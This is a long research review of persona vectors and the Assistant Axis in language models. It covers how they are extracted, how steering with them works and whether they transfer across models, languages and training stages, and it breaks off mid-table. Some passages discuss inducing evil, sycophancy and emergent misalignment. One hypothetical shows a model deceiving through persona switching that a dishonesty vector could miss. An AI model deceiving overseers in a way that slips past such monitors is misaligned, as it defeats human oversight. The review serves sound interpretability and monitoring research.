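# Do persona directions found in small open-weight language models hold in frontier systems?

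## How personas are measured in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text usually has a recognizable character, which researchers call a persona. The default persona is a helpful assistant, but a prompt or a round of training can turn it into a pirate, a flatterer or a villain. Researchers have found that personas are reflected in the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A persona often corresponds to a direction in the high-dimensional space of activations, and shifting the activations along that direction changes the character of the text. Developers would like to use such directions to detect when a model's persona is going wrong, and perhaps to correct it.

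Most of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, are closed, so only the developer and people it authorizes can inspect their internals. This makes it hard to check whether findings from small open models carry over to frontier systems. The answer is also easy to misstate, because "carry over" can mean several different things.

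### Activations and the two stages of training

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations that persona research mostly uses. The vector has 3,584 entries in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Nobody assigned a meaning to any single entry, but many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

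A language model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a villain's speech about as readily as a doctor's advice. In a second stage, post-training, developers train it to answer questions, using curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the base model to play a particular character, the Assistant. A persona direction could in principle come from either stage, and which one it comes from matters a good deal for whether we should expect to find it in other models.

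### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes their work. They used two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

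The procedure needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description of it. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, in the newsletter The Batch, another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait ("You are an evil AI") and the other for its opposite ("You are a helpful AI"). Claude also writes 40 neutral questions that could reveal the trait, such as one asking how people should treat animals. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, ten times each.

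A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows a version of the method that keeps answers to the trait-seeking prompt only if they score at least 50, and answers to the opposing prompt only if they score below 50. All answers must also score at least 50 for coherence. The filter matters because models often refuse to play a villain, and those refusals would otherwise be counted as "evil" answers.

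What remains is arithmetic. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, average again over all the answers in each pile, and subtract. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the persona vector at a given layer as

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the mean activation of the answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the mean of those that do not. This is a difference of means. Whatever the two piles have in common, such as the language or the topics of the questions, cancels out. Whatever differs between them stays in, wanted or not. If the evil answers also happen to be more theatrical, the vector will be partly a theatricality vector.

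Researchers use the vector in two ways. To read a trait, they project an activation h onto it: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of v. The result is a single number for how far the activation lies along that direction. To change a trait, they steer, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + c·v

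A positive c should amplify the trait and a negative c should suppress it. Steering tests whether the direction has a causal effect. A projection that rises and falls with sycophancy might only be tracking something that accompanies sycophancy, but if adding the vector makes the text more sycophantic, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behavior.

### What the vectors did in the first two models

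The vectors passed the steering test for all three main traits. For example, steering with the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts, and steering with the "hallucination" vector produced invented information. For monitoring, Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the projection was higher, the answer showed more of the trait. The prompts shifted the trait strongly in both directions, so a slight shift in an ordinary conversation would presumably be harder to detect.

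The most practical results concern fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset. The researchers built datasets that induce bad traits, sometimes indirectly. For example, a model trained on mistaken answers to math problems showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Subtracting the persona vector after training reversed the change but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training, which the researchers call preventative steering, worked better. The added vector already supplies the shift in character that the weights would otherwise learn from the data, so removing it after training removes most of the shift.

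The same group measured the difference in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short question-and-answer conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but this kind of training also makes a model hallucinate more. Steering against this after training returned hallucination to its original level and cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reached the same level of hallucination with 79% accuracy and left MMLU scores intact. The accuracy gap is large, but it was measured for only one trait in one 7-billion-parameter model.

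Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to screen data before training. For each example, they measured how much further the dataset's answer lay along the persona vector than the answer the model would have given itself. They tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the highest-scoring examples raised the trait compared with training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed it. Some of the flagged examples would not have looked suspect to a human reader, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector.

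### Role vectors, principal components and the Assistant Axis

Mapping whole characters takes a slightly different method from mapping traits, because a character such as an oracle or a ghost has no opposite, while a trait such as sycophancy does. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles and had Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play each one. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into those fully in character, those that took on some of the role but still identified the model as an AI, and those that ignored the role. A role vector is the mean activation over a role's answers. Lu and colleagues computed separate vectors for the fully and partly in-character answers, provided there were at least ten of that kind, which gave each model between 377 and 463 vectors.

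Principal component analysis is the usual way to simplify several hundred points in a space of several thousand dimensions. It subtracts the average of all the vectors, then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component or PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC1, and so on. If a few components account for most of the spread, the points lie close to a low-dimensional space, here called persona space. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. Persona is only part of what activations represent. Across ordinary Assistant answers, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation, and Lu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the content and syntax of the response.

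Researchers have to interpret a principal component by looking at the roles at either end, and PC1 may not mean the same thing in another model. Lu and colleagues therefore define their main direction, the Assistant Axis, as another difference of means. They take the mean activation while the model answers the same 240 questions behaving normally, and subtract the mean of all the fully in-character role vectors. This axis lies close to PC1 in their three models. They recommend this definition to anyone repeating the work on other models.

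Suppose a model has only three numbers per token. If the default Assistant's mean activation is (4, 1, 0) and the mean across the roles is (1, 1, 2), the axis is the first mean minus the second, or (3, 0, −2). Its length is the square root of 9 + 4, about 3.61, and dividing the axis by that length gives the unit axis.

| Activation | Entries | Projection on the unit axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant mean | (4, 1, 0) | 12 / 3.61 ≈ 3.33 |
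| Role mean | (1, 1, 2) | (3 − 4) / 3.61 ≈ −0.28 |
| A new activation | (2, 1, 1) | (6 − 2) / 3.61 ≈ 1.11 |

The second entry does not affect the projection because it is the same for the Assistant and the roles. The average role's projection is not zero, so a projection is meaningful only when compared with others from the same model. The new activation lies about 38% of the way from the average role to the default Assistant. Steering it by two units along the axis would raise its projection from 1.11 to 3.11, nearly to the default Assistant's. Any activation with the same first and third entries also has a projection of 1.11, whatever its second entry. In a real model, very different characters can therefore share a position on the axis. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon are at similar distances from the Assistant.

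Traits and roles both start from a concept that a researcher has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, under pressure to use only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is nearly always zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is active, and they can steer with its direction as they can with a persona vector. An SAE can find a persona that nobody thought to look for, but researchers must first train it on a great many activations from the model they are studying, and their labels for its features are interpretations.

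### Comparing models whose activations do not line up

Measuring the angle between persona vectors extracted from Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B cannot show whether the two models share a persona direction, because Qwen's vector has 3,584 entries and Llama's has 4,096.

Even when two models have the same width, their directions can't be compared entry by entry. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 4,096 entries, but entry 12 in one has no connection to entry 12 in the other. Suppose a second model is identical to the three-number model except that its first and third entries have traded places. It behaves the same way, and every projection in the table above stays the same. Yet its Assistant Axis is now (−2, 0, 3), and the cosine similarity between that and the original (3, 0, −2) is −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way,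 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.) Scale also differs between models, sometimes greatly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared hidden states on texts of the same class and found an average variance per entry of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a raw steering strength that works in one would be meaningless in the other.

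Two common methods avoid the problem by replacing coordinates with the names of the roles or traits, which the models share.

One way to compare persona directions across two models is to correlate role scores. In each model, researchers measure how closely every role vector aligns with a direction such as PC1, which gives one score per role (consultant, ghost and so on). Both models use the same list of roles, so researchers can correlate the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the direction ranks the roles similarly in both models. Lu and colleagues compare their three models this way. The method tests one direction at a time, so agreement on PC1 doesn't show whether the models agree on PC2 or PC3.

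The other way is to compare tables of pairwise distances, a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. For each model, researchers fill in a table of how similar every role or trait is to every other, then correlate the two tables. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) does this for 21 emotions, which make 210 pairs, in twelve models with widths from 1,152 to 4,096. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to compare a model with people. It represents each of 385 traits both as a profile of people's average ratings across 2,000 fictional characters and as an activation vector from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The two resulting tables correlated at 0.77. Because each trait appears in hundreds of pairs, the entries are not independent and the usual significance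 tests do not apply. Researchers usually shuffle the trait labels many times instead and count how often the shuffled tables correlate at least as strongly as the real ones. In a test on a subset of 220 traits, none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation that high.

Distance tables can be misleading when a model's activations all point in nearly the same direction. In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, activations for unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Its emotion distance table correlated at only about 0.2 with that of every other model Jeong examined, including its own post-trained version. Rescaling the table does not help, because correlation does not depend on scale. Jeong advises reporting how similar the activations are overall alongside every comparison, and treating extreme cases as unreliable rather than as truly different.

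### Four senses of "generalizes"

When researchers write that persona directions generalize, they may have any of four claims in mind.

The least demanding kind of transfer is method transfer, where the same recipe, run afresh on a new model, yields a vector that works. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the recipe of Chen and colleagues to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Of 19 general traits, steering could amplify 16 in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, where another 7 were already strong by default. The recipe failed entirely for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the positive examples that the recipe needed. Even working vectors in both models don't show that the two have anything in common beyond the name of the trait, since subtracting one average from another always produces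 some vector.

Structural similarity means that different models arrange personas in the same way, with the same characters close together and the same ones far apart. Researchers measure it by correlating scores and distance tables across models. These correlations do not measure behavior, and models with similar structure can behave differently. Jeong's emotion tables for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, about average for the models that had well-spread activations. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the Qwen model gave up its correct one in 8 of 10 scenarios and the Llama model in 2 of 10. This example covers only one pair of small models, and it concerns emotions rather than personas.

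Causal similarity means that steering along corresponding directions has similar effects in different models, even if the directions themselves don't match. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering effect does not identify one vector as the true one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. Their earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but still steered the finished model toward the trait. How well a direction detects a trait also doesn't establish how well it steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker searched for the best directions for detecting and for steering truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept,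 the directions that steered best were at least as close to the plain difference of means as the ones that detected best.

The strongest claim is direct transfer, meaning that a vector, or a setting such as steering strength, works in a new model without refitting. Vectors can transfer this way only between closely related models, which share a width and a coordinate system. In the OLMo-3 result, for example, vectors from a base model worked unchanged in its post-trained descendant. Direct transfer also largely succeeded in gpt-oss-20b, the one model where method transfer failed. Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of that model and put it into the original, where it recovered the trait, although some refusals still appeared in the model's written reasoning.

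To translate a direction between unrelated models, researchers first have to fit a map, usually a linear one, by running both models on the same text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors moved from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version mostly kept their effects. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that vectors that change the language of the answer transferred from a 2-billion to a 9-billion Gemma model well for some languages and poorly for others. Across model families, Sadeghi and Becker found that a translated detector kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance, while translated steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairings. Fitting such a map requires activations from both models, so an outside researcher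 with a vector from a small open model cannot test it on a closed one.

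## The view that personas are inherited from human text and so shared across models

An outside researcher who cannot read a frontier model's activations needs some other reason to think that its personas are organized like those of a small open model. The best-developed reason is that both models learned their characters from human writing. If flatterers and villains recur in text, any model that predicts text well has to learn those patterns, whichever company trained it.

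### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

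The first claim rests on the idea that predicting human text requires some representation of the people in it. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story, the model needs some representation of what David wants and how far he would go to get it. Continuing a forum argument or a politician's speech requires the same kind of representation.

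The second claim treats post-training as a kind of detective work about who the Assistant is. After pretraining, many hypotheses are open: the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt x with an answer y, counts as evidence, and the weight on each possible character c changes roughly as in Bayes' rule:

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × probability that c would answer x with y

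Suppose a model starts with 99% of its weight on a modern speaker and 1% on a 19th-century speaker. Training then rewards an answer that uses an archaic bird name, which the modern speaker would use once in a thousand times and the 19th-century speaker half the time. Multiplying each speaker's weight by the probability of using the name gives 0.00099 and 0.005, so the 19th-century speaker now has about 83% of the weight. These numbers are invented, but researchers saw the effect when they trained a model to use archaic bird names and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. They think the strictest version of the idea, that fine-tuning only reweights characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

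Post-training would reuse these characters instead of building something new because adapting what exists is an easy way to fit the training data. Pretraining has already produced flexible machinery for simulating agents with all sorts of goals, and post-training mostly involves conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have had. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which reshaped one set of forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a second set from scratch.

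They also cite evidence from inside models. SAEs trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. When researchers amplify features that are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic or sarcastic, the Assistant behaves the same way. But they warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case researchers would keep finding reuse because their tools work best on reused features.

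### From one model to many

Marks and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens to a single model during its training. To conclude that different models share a persona geometry, we need a longer argument:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model representations of many characters.
2. Post-training reuses those representations.
3. Different developers pretrain on broadly similar text.
4. Networks that learn from similar text arrange the characters in similar ways.
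5. So persona directions found in one model have counterparts in others, including frontier models.

The first two steps make up the persona selection model. The third is plausible but hard to check, since most frontier developers do not publish their training data. The fourth is an assumption, because two networks could predict David's behavior equally well and still organize their representations of people differently.

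There is still a decent case for the fourth step. Pirates write more like sailors than like auditors in any large collection of text, and a model that represents pirates and sailors similarly can reuse what it learns about one to predict the other. The pressure to learn such similarities should be strongest for broad distinctions that appear everywhere, such as professional versus theatrical speech, and weaker for fine ones. It applies only to the relationships among characters, so it supports structural similarity but is little evidence for direct transfer.

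Comparing finished assistants cannot establish that human text is the reason they share personas. Lu and colleagues found that three model families rank roles in much the same order on their first principal component, but all three had also been post-trained to be polite, professional assistants, which could explain the similarity. Experiments on base models, which have not had this training, are therefore especially important to the argument.

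A persona that exists before post-training may still not come from human text. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models, avoids calling its misaligned persona strictly inherited from pretraining, because modern pretraining data may already contain text written by aligned models. Marks and colleagues likewise think that information about earlier chatbots influences the personas of current ones. Such data could make models even more alike, especially in how they represent an AI assistant, but the mechanism would differ from inheritance from human text. The resemblance would depend on when developers collected their data and how much chatbot output it contained.

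### Looking for the Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues looked for persona space in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They took answers that the post-trained model had written in character for the 275 roles, ran that text through the base model and recorded its activations, rather than having the base model play the roles itself. Then they computed role vectors and principal components as before. The two versions share a coordinate system, so their vectors can be compared directly. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99.

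Since both versions processed the same text, the result shows that the base model already separates a bard's answers from an analyst's along nearly the same directions as the post-trained model, so post-training did not have to create them. The experiment does not show whether the base model would produce the same arrangement when writing in character itself. It also does not establish whether the directions represent a speaker's character or only prose style, since a bard's answers are also written very differently from an analyst's.

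Some of the agreement would probably appear whatever the researchers measured. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the same text is likely to produce similar activations in the base and post-trained models. A useful control would test whether directions unrelated to persona, such as topic, match less closely. The figure of 0.99 is especially hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences can have nearly parallel activations, as in the small Gemma model described earlier. The principal components are better evidence because the analysis first subtracts what all the roles have in common.

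In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave each base model openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with no hint about who was speaking, and generated 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the continuations into categories.

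Steering toward the Assistant made both base models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often, and religious or spiritual purposes far less often. Both also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. So the direction already pointed toward helpful humans before post-training. Lu and colleagues think it later acquired other associations, such as being an AI.

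Gemma's self-descriptions became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. It is hard to draw conclusions from only two models, but this difference fits the idea that models share the broad features of a persona direction and vary in its finer associations.

Marks and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that the same axis exists in the models' pretrained counterparts, which goes a little further than the data. Lu and colleagues compared principal components only in Gemma, had only steering results for Llama, and tested no base version of Qwen 3 32B.

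*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of emotion representations, supports the view that representations come from human text, but makes it less clear that models share the same geometry. It reports that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) detect emotion as accurately in base models as in their post-trained versions, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. It also reports that alignment training restructures the geometry of the representations. If so, two models trained on similar text could still end up with different geometries.

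### When persona vectors appear during pretraining

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version covers only two points in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked persona vectors through pretraining by extracting them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers changed how they extracted the vector. They described a character in the third person, such as Alex, who wants to cause harm, and had the model continue a sentence like "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They then steered the same checkpoint with the resulting vector. To make checkpoints comparable, they set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation.

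Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of about 6 trillion tokens. The representations may form even earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. To test whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect, the researchers also steered with random directions and with vectors made by shuffling the labels on the continuations. The effects of these controls were near zero, while those of the real vectors were 3 to 10 times as large.

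The evil vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas the humor vector had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and fairly simple to express, while humor requires linguistic skills that the base model is still acquiring. If they are right, the claim that persona directions come from pretraining is better supported for some traits than for others.

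The earliest vectors also still steered the finished OLMo model, as described earlier. Post-training had three stages, and the researchers measured the vectors' effects after each:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Change in steering effects |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | Weaker for impolite only |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | Weaker for evil and sycophantic |
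| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks with checkable answers | Slight further weakening |

This is strong evidence for the first two steps of the argument, but only in one model. Post-training changed how easily the vectors could bring out each trait, but did not replace the directions.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on Apertus 8B, a multilingual open model with a different data mix and training recipe. Persona vectors were already present at its first public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and most of the early vectors also steered the post-trained model. The main exception was evil, whose vectors had almost no effect on the post-trained model until 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens. In OLMo, evil was the quickest trait to form, and its early vectors still worked after post-training.

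In both OLMo and Apertus, the evil continuations also became more sadistic as pretraining went on. The sycophantic continuations became less evasive in OLMo but not in Apertus. We should expect roughly this pattern if similar text produces broadly similar personas, although two models are too few to separate the effect of the text from that of their other differences.

### How much similarity to expect

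Features inherited from a common ancestor can differ considerably. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper, for example, contain corresponding bones in very different proportions. Persona directions in two models might likewise correspond but differ in how strongly they affect behavior.

Steering strengths vary even within a single model family. For the impolite vector in Apertus, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a strength of 0.15 times the typical activation length in the base model and 0.7 times in the post-trained one. They chose these strengths partly to keep the text coherent, so the ratio is not a precise measure of resistance to steering. But reusing the base model's setting in the post-trained model would have applied less than a quarter of the strength they chose for it.

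The most systematic test of what carries over between models measured behavior. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their personas were kinds of people, described by 57 attributes such as gender and risk tolerance. They changed one attribute at a time, asked the model to choose between two answers, and measured how much its preference shifted.

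Post-training generally preserved the direction of these shifts. If describing someone as more tolerant of risk pushed the base model toward an answer, it usually pushed the post-trained model the same way. But the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the model pair. The change also varied within a model. Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but shrank the effect of gender in all three tasks.

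Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the pattern of amplification in one model helps predict the pattern in another. They compared two predictions of a model's post-trained behavior, both starting from its own base version. One multiplied all the persona effects by a single number. The other used the attribute-by-attribute pattern from a different model, with its overall strength adjusted to fit. The borrowed pattern did worse in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. With a second adjustment, it was neither significantly worse nor significantly better in any of them.

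Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 are the most informative pair because they share a base model, so their pretraining is identical rather than just similar. Neither model's pattern predicted the other's significantly better than a single multiplier did. The patterns did predict better than randomly shuffled ones, so they carried some information.

Another of their comparisons gives the view more support. They predicted one model's persona effects directly from another's and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that personas have no effect. The median score was 0.47, so quite different models respond to personas in partly similar ways. Predictions made by scaling up the effects in a model's own base version scored between 0.62 and 0.79. These results concern models' answers rather than their activations, so they leave open whether the underlying geometry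 matches. But a developer who wants to know what a persona will do in a frontier model also needs the behavior to carry over.

Differences in pretraining can also make two base models that behave almost identically become noticeably different assistants, even after the same kind of post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of misalignment, it was better by an average of 3.9 points. Most of the gap between the training methods emerged only after post-training.

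### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant persona accounts for a model's behavior, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. People often illustrate this idea with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs simulated characters, and any goals belong to the characters.

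Persona monitoring would be harder in an intermediate case, where post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole is deceptive but no character is lying, so a persona vector for dishonesty might not detect the deception.

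Some evidence suggests that post-training affects more than the text a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result about a 50% chance. The Assistant's preferences may be affecting text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, or the model itself may have acquired them. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

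Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack. Marks and colleagues cite a study that put the share below 1%, but these features often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, which are important to how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues say there is no good way yet to tell whether such features extend the Assistant persona or represent something learned from scratch.

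Their largest doubt is about much heavier post-training in the future, which they expect to make models less similar to their base versions and to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. That would weaken the second step of the argument for shared geometry, starting with frontier models. They also say that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making the persona selection model noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do, though this is their impression from working with the models, not a measurement.

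## The view that persona directions depend on the model, the language and the method

Two models may appear to have similar persona directions because they were trained on similar text, or because the same researchers measured both with the same roles, questions, prompts and judge. A persona vector is an average of the model's activations, at a layer the researcher chose, over text that the researcher asked for and a judge approved. That text is nearly always in English. A skeptic can accept that such vectors work and still doubt that agreement among a few open models shows how an unexamined frontier model represents personas.

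### How one recipe can make two models look alike

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write one set of questions and role prompts, gave it to all three of their models, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge every answer. This is good practice, because any difference between the models could otherwise come from the materials. However, the shared materials could also explain some of the agreement between the models.

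The role list matters because it shapes PC1. A list with many ghosts and leviathans and many analysts and reviewers will tend to produce a PC1 that runs from fantastical to professional in any model that can tell the two kinds of writing apart. It can also inflate the correlation between models. Suppose half the roles have scores scattered around +d and the other half around −d, with a standard deviation of s within each half. If two models agree on which half each role belongs to, and on nothing else, their scores still correlate at

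r = d² / (d² + s²)

With d = 3 and s = 1, the correlation is 0.9. Researchers could check for this by computing the correlation within each half separately, or by giving each model a different role list and testing whether the resulting axes rank a third set of roles similarly. Lu and colleagues ran a weaker check, repeating the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles. They again found a first component with Assistant-like traits, such as conscientious and methodical, at one end. They also think their role list is probably incomplete.

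A shared judge could inflate the similarity between models by removing answers that differ. If one model tends to play a ghost as melancholy, another plays it as menacing, and the judge accepts only menacing ghosts, the first model's remaining answers will resemble the second model's more than its typical answers do. Changing the judge or keeping all the answers would test for this effect.

Prompts raise a similar problem. If the prompts for "ghost" mention mist and sorrow, both models will probably write about mist and sorrow. If they represent those words similarly, they would then appear to represent ghosts similarly. To test for this, researchers could convert all the answers to vectors with an unrelated text-embedding model and build a table of the distances between them. Any agreement between the two language models that this table doesn't explain is better evidence of shared personas.

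### What happens when researchers change the recipe

The choice of judge seems to matter little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their extraction in OLMo-3 7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, and the two vectors for each trait had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 or more. But both judges are language models and may rate evil by similar criteria.

There is also some evidence that it doesn't matter much which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors extracted with prompts from several models, including small open ones, all worked in Llama 3 8B. This experiment compared scores on a personality test, so the vectors may still have pointed in different directions.

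The kind of text used for extraction matters far more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors from OLMo, one each from the hypothetical situations described earlier, dialogues and short stories. Every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector raised the model's evil score by an average of about 10 to 13 points out of 100.

The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. In OLMo, the vector from hypothetical situations produced more attacks by people whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. In Apertus 8B, the dialogue vector made sadism more pronounced. Changing the kind of text used to build the vector therefore affected the two models differently, which a comparison using only one kind of text would not have shown.

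In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the usual difference of means with the first principal component of the activations for five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

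I would not read too much into this result.

Its two most dissimilar vectors, for sentiment in Llama, were more than 120 degrees apart and still had similar effects, which may only mean that neither did much at the strength tested. The trait scores may also have been too coarse. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed Qwen's next-token scores almost as much as steering for formality did (40.9 against 43.7), yet the classifiers detected little change.

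### One model in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis from one model, Qwen3-32B, separately in each of 31 languages. They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions from Lu and colleagues, translated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller sample made little difference in English, where the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969.

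Across the other 30 languages, cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling noise can't explain most of the gap between Swahili and English. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, and the corresponding English figure was 0.969. If the two languages shared the same underlying axis and differed only through independent noise, we would expect a similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

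Similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.77). The pattern also appeared when the researchers extracted a persona vector by the method of Chen and colleagues, contrasting the Assistant with five very different roles:

| Share of Common Crawl pages | Assistant Axis: mean similarity to English | Persona vector: mean similarity to English |
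|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.846 | 0.918 |
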